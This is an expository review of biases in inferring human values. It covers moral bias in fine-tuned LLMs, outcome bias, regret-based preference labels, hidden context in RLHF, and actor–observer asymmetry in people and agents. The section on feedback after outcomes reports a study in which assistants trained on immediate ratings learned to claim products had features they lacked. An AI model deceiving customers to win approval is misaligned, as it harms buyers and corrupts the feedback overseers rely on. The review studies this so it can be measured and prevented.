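In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested for the Knobe effect in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of language models. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional each effect was from 0 to 10, and gave 283 answers per scenario.

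The researchers compared pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

| | Harmful effect, fine-tuned | Beneficial effect, fine-tuned | Difference, fine-tuned | Difference, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.51 |
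| Gemma-2-27B | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 | 0.39 |

In an earlier study, people gave averages of 7.62 and 4.47, a difference of 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues treat this figure as a rough guide because only 22 people took part, and they rated just 20 of the scenarios. The three smaller models in the table also rated beneficial side effects as more intentional than people did, so they seem to overestimate intention in general, as well as distinguishing between good and bad effects.

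The pretrained models showed little asymmetry, although they had presumably been trained on plenty of text by people who make such judgements. This suggests that imitating human writing is not enough to produce the effect. However, these models' average ratings were all between 3.5 and 5.6, and a model whose ratings barely depended on the story would also show almost no difference. Fine-tuning may therefore have created the asymmetry or only made it visible. The researchers favour the second explanation. They leave open how much of the effect comes from training on raters' preferences and how much from training on example answers.

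They then tried to remove the effect by layer patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a set of internal numbers called activations. The researchers gave the same scenario to the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned version's activations with the pretrained version's, then let the remaining fine-tuned layers produce the answer. Patching the most effective layer reduced the difference between harmful and beneficial effects to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

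Raimondi and colleagues conclude that a few middle-to-late layers encode the bias and that patching removes it with little damage to other abilities. The first conclusion goes further than the patching result supports. A layer's activations depend on all the layers before it, so patching them discards everything fine-tuning changed up to that point. The result shows that the bias depends on those changes, but not that a single layer contains it.

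Patching also reversed some other effects of fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Mistral's accuracy was 43% before fine-tuning, 56% after and 46% with the patch. Its scores on some other tests rose with the patch, so the average hardly changed. None of the four tests measured whether a patched model could still tell a deliberate act from an accident. The experiments covered only models with up to 9 billion parameters and a single prompt format, and patching requires access to the model's pretrained version.

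### Judging a decision by its result

The chairman knew what his programme would do, but people cannot know in advance how a choice will turn out when the result depends on chance. Observers often judge the choice by its result anyway. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in 1988. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions that differed in outcome and in who made them.

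Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of the experiment with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused him pain and had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

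| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The corresponding effects in 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21, and the effect across all 15 cases was 0.90. The original students saw both outcomes and could remember their earlier ratings, which may have made them more consistent. In the replication, each person saw only one outcome. No group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the replication cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

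It can be reasonable to give the outcome some weight. Suppose half of physicians choose patients well, so that only 4% of their patients die, and the other half choose badly and lose 12%. The overall risk is still 8%. If a patient dies, the probability that his physician is one of the worse judges rises from 50% to 75%, and if he survives, it falls to 48%. A patient usually has less private medical knowledge for the outcome to reveal, and the effect was smaller when the patient made the decision. But this does not explain the whole effect, because the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not affect such judgements still rated the successful decisions higher (d = 0.64).

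A similar error can occur when language models learn from their own experience. Some AI agents write lessons after each task and read them before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a chance failure leads these agents to write lessons that give bad advice. In 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, one with a clearly better record over hundreds of runs. A script described a previous run in which the better tool had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson about that run, then a new session of the same model read both the lesson and the full record before choosing a tool.

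A single failure should make almost no difference. If a tool has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate from 90% to 89.7%. Yet the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading a lesson about the failure. When they read an irrelevant note instead, they chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases, although they still had the information about the failure.

The bias was about 4 percentage points when the record stated that failures were independent of one another, and about 18 points when it didn't. Without that statement, however, inferring a continuing fault could have been reasonable. Six of the 11 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed a clear effect. The effect was small or absent in the other five, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

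The instructions for writing lessons probably contributed to the problem. After a failure, they called for ways to recover, which encouraged the models to recommend a change. When Nakayashiki used the same instructions after successes and failures, with an option to say that nothing needed to change, the models chose the worse tool in 3.1% of cases. Telling the models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the figure only to 7.5%.

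Language models can also rely on results when people would consider effort. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues) described pairs of contestants lifting a box together. When both produced the same force, people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder. GPT-4 and two related models gave both contestants about equal credit. These answers are about responsibility, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models infer goals. But effort is often a better sign of what someone wants than output, which also depends on strength.

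### Two meanings of a preference label

A rater who compares two recordings of behaviour may choose the one that turned out better or the one that shows better decisions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that nearly all methods for learning rewards from such comparisons assume that raters add up the rewards in each recording. The total takes the place of the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. They propose that raters respond to regret instead, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

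regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a)), summing over every step in the recording

V*(s) is the highest average future reward that the person can get from situation s. Q*(s, a) is the average future reward if she takes action a and then makes the best possible choices. The regret of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), so the best action always has a regret of 0, even if it turns out badly. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the score becomes minus the regret.

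An example from one of their proofs shows how the two kinds of label can differ. A safe option yields 0. A gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, so it yields 0.5 on average and is the better choice.

| Recording | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gamble that wins | 11 | 0 |
| Gamble that loses | −10 | 0 |

A rater who judges by summed reward will almost always prefer the safe option to the gamble that lost, but one who judges by regret will prefer the gamble 62% of the time, because taking it was the right decision.

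Now suppose the prize is 9, so that the gamble loses 0.5 on average and the safe option is better. A rater who goes by summed reward still ranks the winning gamble first, the safe option second and the losing gamble third. If she never makes mistakes, she gives the same labels whether the prize is 11 or 9, so we can't tell from them whether the gamble is worth taking. If she makes mistakes as the Boltzmann model predicts, we could in principle tell from how often she makes them. She would choose the safe option over the winning gamble about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 when it is 9, but no realistic dataset would reliably show the difference. A rater who goes by regret, by contrast, reverses her preferences when the prize changes.

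A learner can also misread labels based on regret. If it assumes the labels reflect summed reward, it will infer that winning and losing are each worth 0.5 more than the safe option. It will correctly take the gamble, but it will value winning and losing equally. If someone offered to guarantee the win for a small fee, it would refuse. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of confusion between the quality of a decision and the reward for its result.

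Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's labels better than summed reward did in a game about driving a delivery vehicle around a grid. This shows that raters consider more than the rewards within the recording. For example, a car speeding towards a wall may not have lost any points yet, while a car that has just avoided a crash may have lost some for a scrape. The speeding car would then have the higher summed reward, but the other car would have the lower regret. The result does not show whether raters ignore luck, because nothing in the game depended on chance. The researchers suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the comparison is presented.

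*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to influence which standard raters used. Raters' choices moved towards summed reward or regret when they were shown that measure for each recording or taught to calculate it. Changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects. Training in one game carried over to another for summed reward but not for regret, perhaps because regret is harder to work out. Developers who want raters to judge decisions may therefore need to train them on the task itself. Even that may not remove the influence of luck, since the participants who rejected judging the heart operation by its outcome still did so.

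### Feedback after the consequences are known

Someone who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation often has to guess what its advice will lead to, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting ratings after people have seen the consequences. They trained small Llama models as shop assistants. Another language model played the customer, decided what to buy, and compared the service in two conversations. In ordinary RLHF it made this comparison immediately, while in the new method it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the resolution it wanted.

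With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. The assistant learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Feedback after a simulated outcome removed this incentive, because the simulation did not depend on the assistant's claims. The simulation need not be perfectly accurate, as long as those claims cannot change it.

The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. Each participant needed a product that met a certain requirement, questioned the assistant and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and they could return it. Real value was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

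| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were almost equally popular at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one was misleading people. The study is good evidence that raters can reward false reassurance, although the participants saw prewritten replies and did not provide the training labels.

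Feedback given after the outcome is riskier when the result depends on luck than when it depends on a fact the assistant could have reported truthfully, such as a television's resolution. Suppose an assistant advises travellers to skip insurance. On 95% of trips nothing goes wrong and the traveller saves 1 unit, but on the other 5% she loses 100, so skipping insurance costs 4.05 units on average. If raters compare one insured trip with one uninsured trip and prefer whichever turned out better, they will favour the uninsured trip 95% of the time. A preference model trained on these comparisons to score the advice will then rate skipping insurance higher by ln 19, or about 2.9.

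More comparisons of this kind would not correct the error, because each one records only which trip went better, not by how much. Raters could instead score every simulated trip in proportion to what the traveller gained or lost. The average of those scores over enough trips would favour buying the insurance.

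## Self-explanations compared with observers' explanations

Instead of guessing a person's goals, we can ask her. Psychologists long believed that her answer would differ predictably from an observer's. In 1972, Edward Jones, who had run the Castro experiments with Harris, and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own actions by the situation, while observers explain the same actions by lasting dispositions. Psychologists call this the actor–observer asymmetry. For example, a student who hands in an essay late blames a busy week, while his tutor decides that he is disorganised.

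The actor-observer asymmetry is a difference between how actors and observers explain the actor's behaviour, whereas correspondence bias concerns what an observer infers from behaviour constrained by the situation. If actors and observers overestimated the role of dispositions by the same amount, there would be a bias but no asymmetry.

### A famous finding that mostly disappeared

In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson quote psychologists who called the asymmetry "pervasive" and "firmly established". They then summarise Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies from 113 articles. The average effect was between d = −0.015 and d = 0.095, depending on the statistical model and how the explanations were scored. Correcting for possible unpublished null results reduced it to 0. For decades, psychologists had cited a handful of early supportive studies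 and largely ignored the many that found no asymmetry or the opposite one.

The average effect was zero partly because two opposite effects cancel out. Actors cited the situation more than observers did for negative events, as Jones and Nisbett predicted, but less for positive events. The predicted asymmetry also appeared when the event was hypothetical, or when the researchers portrayed the actor as highly unusual. In 20 studies that let people explain behaviour in their own words, the average effect was 0.32. It was 0.42 in the ten of these that looked only at people who knew each other well, although Jones and Nisbett had expected the difference to be smaller for such people than for strangers.

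Malle and colleagues ran six further studies, mostly to test whether the original claim would hold when people gave explanations in their own words, and found no evidence for it. They argue that explanations of deliberate actions shouldn't be divided into "person" and "situation". People usually explain these actions by giving the person's reasons, which are the beliefs and desires she acted on, or the background to those reasons, such as her personality or culture. If Ian works a 14-hour day, "a project was due" mentions his situation, but it explains his choice through something he believed. "He is driven to achieve" gives background that Ian need not have considered.

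Under this division, actors and observers did differ. People explaining their own actions gave more reasons and less background than observers did, and a larger share of their reasons were beliefs rather than desires. The woman who walked past the near café because she thought it was closed would probably say so, while an observer might say that she wanted the food at the other one. A system that learned from observers' explanations might therefore mistake beliefs for desires, although these studies did not test that. Her own account may also be wrong, since Malle and colleagues found that the differences came partly from the wish to make a good impression.

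A designer who trusted the 1972 claim might adjust every observer's explanation towards the situation. On average, however, observers do not give the situation less weight than actors do, and for positive events the adjustment would move observers' explanations further from actors' explanations.

### Labels from the person and from outsiders

People who rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions are reporting their own preferences. A hired rater who compares two answers to someone else's question has to infer what that person wanted. The Bradley–Terry formula treats both kinds of rating the same way.

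Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected ratings of the same conversations from users and from outsiders. Crowd workers talked to GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B, either about an emotional experience of their own or about a topic such as the piano, and then rated the conversation from 1 to 5. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders read the text and rated it as if they had been the user. The correlation between the users' preference ratings and the outsiders' average was 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the informational ones. With 50 conversations, a correlation of 0.14 is too small to distinguish from zero.

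In one conversation, a user who was excited about moving out west gave a preference rating of 1, while the outsiders' average was 3.67. But the outsiders' rating of the chatbot's empathy matched the user's, at 4.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the outsiders' ratings. Their agreement with one another was below 0.25 on every question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even at 0.25, the average of three outsiders' ratings would be noisy enough to reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.7. Correcting for this would raise the two correlations to about 0.2 and 0.5, and lower agreement would justify a larger correction. Hiring more outsiders would therefore help, but probably not enough to replace the user's own rating, at least for the emotional conversations.

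Who labeled the data also affected what it seemed to show about users' tastes. Users who thought the chatbot's style resembled their own liked the conversation more, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67. When outsiders judged the similarity, its correlations with users' preferences were −0.19 and 0.19. A developer who had only the outsiders' labels would conclude that style hardly matters. But the users' labels may exaggerate its importance, because people who enjoyed a conversation may be more inclined to say the chatbot talked like them.

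For the informational conversations, the outsiders' ratings of consistency predicted the users' preferences slightly better than the outsiders' guesses at those preferences did (0.47 compared with 0.35). With 46 conversations, the difference could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, though, because outsiders can see from the text whether a conversation is consistent but have to imagine whether they would have enjoyed it.

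Outsiders may do better when they resemble the person they are judging. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that authors reported in their own posts with the emotions that readers saw in those posts. With emotions grouped into broad categories, readers who were demographically similar to the author found all of the reported emotions in the median post, while less similar readers found half. The similar readers were no better at avoiding false guesses. In both groups, the author had not reported about four in ten of the emotions that readers named in the median post. Recognising an emotion is easier to check than recognising a want, so these figures may not carry over to preference labels.

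The harm to a preference model depends on the kind of misreading. Suppose 90% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and outsiders read each user correctly 75% of the time. Then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the labels favour A. The gap between the model's scores for A and B falls from 2.2 to 0.85, but A still scores higher. If outsiders instead misread half of the users who prefer A and none of those who prefer B, only 45% of the labels favour A, and the model scores B higher.

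Users' own labels can also mislead, as with the shoppers who were satisfied until they learned what they had bought. But a user rating her own conversation does not have to guess what she was hoping for.

### When raters differ in ways the model cannot see

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the preference model's input. Hidden context can include the rater's identity, the instructions she followed or a lapse in her reasoning. It also includes whether a label came from a user or an outsider, if a dataset mixes the two without recording the source.

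The main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, or use the space for something else. Suppose 80% of the students who give feedback come from high-income families and lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm. But if all students choose the answer that suits them, 80% of the labels will be for leaving it out.

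| Gain to each low-income student | Average benefit of mentioning the grant | Labels for leaving it out | Score gap for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 80% | 1.4 |

Both rows have the same labels, although mentioning the grant helps on average in one and hurts in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Random mistakes by the students would do very little to help distinguish the two cases. If the students followed the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, about 58% of the labels would favour leaving the grant out in the first case and 59% in the second.

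The preference model follows the majority when there are only two answers, but with more it follows a voting rule called the Borda count. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the model ranks each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The model then ranks B first, because B wins an average of 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, even though most raters prefer A.

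| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The Bradley–Terry model, fitted to these comparisons, ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Its scores predict that 42% do. Without C, which every rater considers worse than B, the model would have ranked A first.

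B may be a sensible compromise, since no rater puts it last. But the ranking depends on which other answers happened to be in the dataset, and raters can exploit this. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Hidden differences are often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the model ranks answers by their average benefit if the differences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The grant breaks this condition because it divides the students much more than typical advice would.

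One proposed preference model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, with a wider range where raters seem to disagree for hidden reasons. It was tested on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model had no information about which instruction each rater had followed. The content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels. This fell to 53% when the labels were combined, so the method detected that relevant information was missing.

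They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary preference model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of the new model did so for 32% when the researchers used its average scores, but for 13% when they used a score near the bottom of each range. It picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

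Such caution works when disagreement is a sign of danger. In the grant example, it would lead to leaving the grant out, because some students dislike the mention and omitting it bothers nobody, but the low-income students need to hear about it. Knowing that raters disagree does not show whose preference should count.

A later method, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, estimates a hidden variable for what kind of person each user is and makes the reward depend on it. A student whose earlier choices favoured advice about cheap colleges could then receive information about the grant even though most students do not want it. The method needs some choices from that student, and if an outsider made them for her, it would learn about the outsider instead.

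### One language model in both roles

Researchers can give a language model identical information and ask it both to explain a failure as its own and to audit it as someone else's. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write 200 records of failed tasks whose causes were deliberately unclear. In half, an AI agent had worked for a person, and the fault could lie in the agent's work or in the person's request. In the other half, one agent had planned the task and another had carried it out.

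Each model read each record twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own work and once as an outside auditor. Both times it chose between an internal cause, meaning the agent's own fault, and an external one. A model showed the actor–observer pattern on a record if it chose the external cause as the agent and the internal cause as the auditor. There were 100 records of each kind, so the percentages in the table are also counts.

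| | Human and agent: actor–observer pattern | Human and agent: reverse | Human and agent: agent at fault both times | Two agents: actor–observer pattern | Two agents: reverse | Two agents: agent at fault both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 94% | 23% | 3% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 72% | 23% | 10% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 79% | 23% | 5% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 83% | 31% | 8% | 31% |
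| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 4% | 51% | 29% | 3% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 3% | 74% | 25% | 4% | 28% |

The records have no correct answers, but the role adds no information about what went wrong, so it should not affect the choice. An ideal observer who thought both causes equally likely might still answer differently the second time, but such changes would go in both directions equally often. Here they mostly went in one direction. The reverse column therefore helps estimate how much of the pattern is noise. On the records with two agents, GPT-5 made 23 changes in the expected direction and 10 in the other, which is much weaker evidence of a bias than GPT-5.1's 23 and 3.

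Li and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry shrinks as models become more capable, and cite GPT-5.1's rate of 5%. That rate is low largely because GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94% of the records involving a person, so few of them could show the asymmetry. A model that always blamed the agent would be perfectly consistent, even if the person's request had been impossible to follow. On the records with two agents, GPT-5.1 showed the asymmetry as often as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

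Li and colleagues call the human asymmetry well established and cite Malle's meta-analysis, which found almost none on average. Their comparison with people may still hold here, because these records all describe failures, and the meta-analysis did find an asymmetry for failures. Records of unexplained successes would be a better test, because the pattern should reverse for successes if the models resemble people.

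Li and colleagues then trained a model to ignore its role. They needed failures with a known cause, so they used questions about financial reports and databases that required one step to retrieve evidence and another to work out an answer from it. The cause was external to the answering agent if the retrieved evidence was incomplete, and internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong. GPT-5.1 wrote examples of reasoning that began with the reaction expected from a role and checked it against the evidence before reaching a conclusion. For each question, one example began with a defensive agent's reaction and another with a critical reviewer's, and both ended with the same correct cause. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward the right format, cause and answer.

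| | Before training | Three-step prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor–observer pattern, financial reports | 22.7% | 14.1% | 5.4% |
| Actor–observer pattern, databases | 22.2% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Correct cause, financial reports | 50.0% | 57.6% | 71.2% |
| Correct cause, databases | 35.4% | 45.8% | 61.4% |

The higher accuracy matters because a model could also become consistent by always giving the same wrong answer. Training had to reward the right cause, because without that reward the pattern remained at 16.8% for financial reports and 27.2% for databases. In the model trained on financial reports, the pattern also fell from 29% to 11% on the ambiguous records with two agents.

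Training reduced the actor–observer pattern more than it reduced the role's overall influence. The trained model still changed its judgement with its role in 12.4% of the financial cases and 21.9% of the database cases, and more than half of those changes did not follow the actor–observer pattern. The size of the original effect is uncertain because the prompts in these tests asked for a defensive agent and a critical observer, so a model that shifted blame was partly following instructions.

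People also judge their own part in joint decisions. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 764 people with 800 simulated agents in the same game. Two partners each chose one of nine locations, and richer locations carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair foraged at the midpoint of their choices and shared the gain or loss equally. Each partner then rated their own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1.

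If both partners judged accurately, their shares would add up to 1 after both wins and losses, so the average player would claim as much blame as credit. People claimed 0.081 more credit than blame, and the simulated agents claimed 0.031 more. Nobody outside the pair judged the same outcomes, so these differences measure self-serving bias but do not test the actor–observer asymmetry.

The agents also differed from people in how they assigned blame. In both groups, the partner who had chosen the riskier location accepted more responsibility. This effect was stronger after a loss than after a win among people, but weaker after a loss among the agents. All 800 agents were copies of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions to be cautious, neutral or bold, so other models may behave differently. For these agents, subtracting the average human bias from their reports would overcorrect by 0.05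 and make them appear to prefer blame to credit.

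## How to test a value-inference system for these errors

Many of the experiments so far leave it unclear whether an inference was wrong, because nobody had measured what the person wanted or how strong the constraint was. A tester can avoid this by controlling both what the demonstrator wants and what the situation allows. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find or simulate demonstrators whose preferences are on record.
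2. Write pairs of cases that differ in one factor, such as a constraint or what the demonstrator knew.
3. Calculate what an ideal observer would conclude from each case.
4. Compare the system's answers with the truth, with the ideal observer and with human judgements, and report the three scores separately.

### Fixing the truth

Simulated demonstrators are the easiest to use, because the tester writes their reward functions. Chan and colleagues chose simulation because researchers cannot give a person a particular bias or look up her true rewards. Researchers could ask her what they are, but would then have to assume that no bias had affected her answer. But simulated demonstrators have only the biases the tester thought of.

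Language models can play demonstrators with assigned preferences. In *Mind or Message* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated over five issues in 40 invented scenarios. Each side had a private table of how many points each issue was worth to it, so the researchers knew what each negotiator cared about most. A model that read the transcripts from one negotiator's side identified the other's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

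With real people, the tester has to measure preferences separately, without the constraint. For example, people could rank lunch dishes for the chance to win their first choice, then order from a restricted menu a week later. Having them rank the dishes twice would show how reliable the measure is. If the two rankings correlate at 0.8, even perfect inferences of people's stable tastes would correlate at only about 0.89 with either ranking.

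### Changing one factor

Several examples from earlier sections can serve as test pairs, because Bayes' rule gives the answers.

| Factor | Difference between the two cases | Ideal observer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Her usual street is open, or closed | Probability that she wants groceries falls from 0.69 to 0.20 |
| Knowledge | She knows the near café is open, or may think it is closed | Probability that she prefers the far café falls from 0.90 to 0.64 |
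| Skill | She chooses roads fairly consistently (β = 1), or more erratically (β = 0.5) | Probability that she wants groceries falls from 0.69 to 0.43 |
| Outcome | The gamble she took wins, or loses | No change in what she wanted |

The tester can also change the observer's own preferences. Li, Chen and colleagues kept each transcript fixed and changed only the points table of the model reading it. The model named the negotiator's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its own table matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% when its interests were opposed. Changing the tone of the negotiator's messages made a difference of 5.3 percentage points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior made none. This is good evidence of projection, though only one model was tested as the reader. Part of the effect could be reasonable if the model treated its own table as a sample of what negotiators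 usually want, as Dawes argued people may do. A prompt stating that the two tables are independent would rule this out. The result also means that a test will overstate a system's accuracy if the demonstrators happen to share its preferences.

To calculate the ideal observer's answer for an assigned essay, the tester has to supply figures that the original experiments left out. The test case could use those from the earlier Castro example, where 30% of students hold the view and 85% of the others would comply, which gives an answer of 0.34. A system that answers 0.30 has treated the assignment as completely binding, and one that answers 0.80 has hardly discounted the essay. A second version without the figures would test what the system assumes about compliance, since it may reason well from stated figures but guess badly when it has to supply its own.

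### Three separate scores

An ideal observer can reason well from limited evidence and still reach a wrong answer. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user repeatedly chooses among three flights, and a model has to learn from these choices which flight to recommend next. Even the ideal observer sometimes recommends the wrong flight, because a few choices do not fully reveal the user's tastes.

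The study compared two versions of a small model, Gemma-2 9B. One learned from the flights users actually preferred and the other from the ideal observer's recommendations. The first agreed with the ideal observer 69% of the time and the second 84%. A tester who scored recommendations only against users' actual preferences would count a sound but unlucky recommendation as a mistake and a lucky guess as a success.

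Comparing a system's conclusions with human judgements tests whether people would find those conclusions natural, but the result depends on the question asked. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how people and five models judged a physician in a story who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. In one comparison, the models' average ratings of the physician's moral character correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 across four versions of the story. But people rated the physician as about equally keen to help others in either case, with a difference of −0.01 on a six-point scale, while all five models rated the physician who reported the fraud as keener, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. A test of goal inference should therefore compare judgements about goals, and not rely on agreement about moral character.

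Agreement with human inferences cannot replace the other two scores. Liu and colleagues found that a model can infer preferences from candy choices much as people do, while greatly misjudging how people choose between gambles.

### A worked test

The museum model, log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d, provides a simple test for an IRL learner. The tester simulates employees who are neutral about a policy (d = 0) and whose employer presses them to praise it (s = 2), so each has an 88% chance of complying. The tester then samples 100 choices and gives them to the learner, which estimates the employees' disposition.

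As an earlier section showed, a learner that omits the pressure should estimate about 2, and one that models it correctly should estimate about 0. The standard error of either estimate is 1/√(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 0.31. The two estimates are more than six standard errors apart, so 100 choices are plenty to distinguish the two learners.

A learner that always answered 0 would also pass, so the tester needs some employees who like the policy and some who are under no pressure. The table gives the expected results for 100 choices of each kind.

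| True disposition | Pressure | Employees who praise the policy | Estimate if the learner omits pressure | Estimate if it models pressure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 3 | 1 | 0.47 |

Smaller mistakes take more data to find. A learner that assumed a pressure of 1.8 would estimate the neutral employees' disposition at 0.2. The tester would need about 950 choices to reduce the standard error to 0.1, which is just small enough to distinguish an estimate of 0.2 from chance.

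Many learners also start with a prior, which pulls their estimates towards the prior's mean. With a bell-curve prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a learner that omitted the pressure would estimate about 1.8 instead of 2. The ideal observer should use the same prior, so the tester doesn't mistake this pull for a partial correction for the pressure.

More realistic IRL tasks have too many rewards to check one by one. The tester can instead plan with the inferred rewards and measure what share of the maximum true reward the plan earns, as Shah and colleagues did with biased demonstrators. The tester should do this after removing the constraint, because a learner that mistakes the constraint's effects for a preference will still predict behaviour perfectly while the constraint lasts. Some demonstrators should also lack a favourite option that the learner assumes they have,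 and have poor options that it assumes they lack, since this combination did the most harm in Freedman and colleagues' tests.

### Calculating the ratio and the flip rate

The constrained-to-free ratio requires four groups of cases, with behaviour for and against something, each under free choice and under constraint. If C is the average attitude that the system infers under constraint, and F is the average under free choice,

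ratio = (C for − C against) / (F for − F against)

Suppose that employees' dispositions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system sees one choice from each employee. If the choices are free, an ideal observer infers an average disposition of 0.413 for employees who praise the policy and −0.413 for those who criticise it. If the employees were pressured with strength 2 towards the choice they made, the averages are 0.137 and −0.137. The correct ratio of the pressured average to the free average is therefore 0.33, while a system that ignores the pressure would give a ratio of 1.

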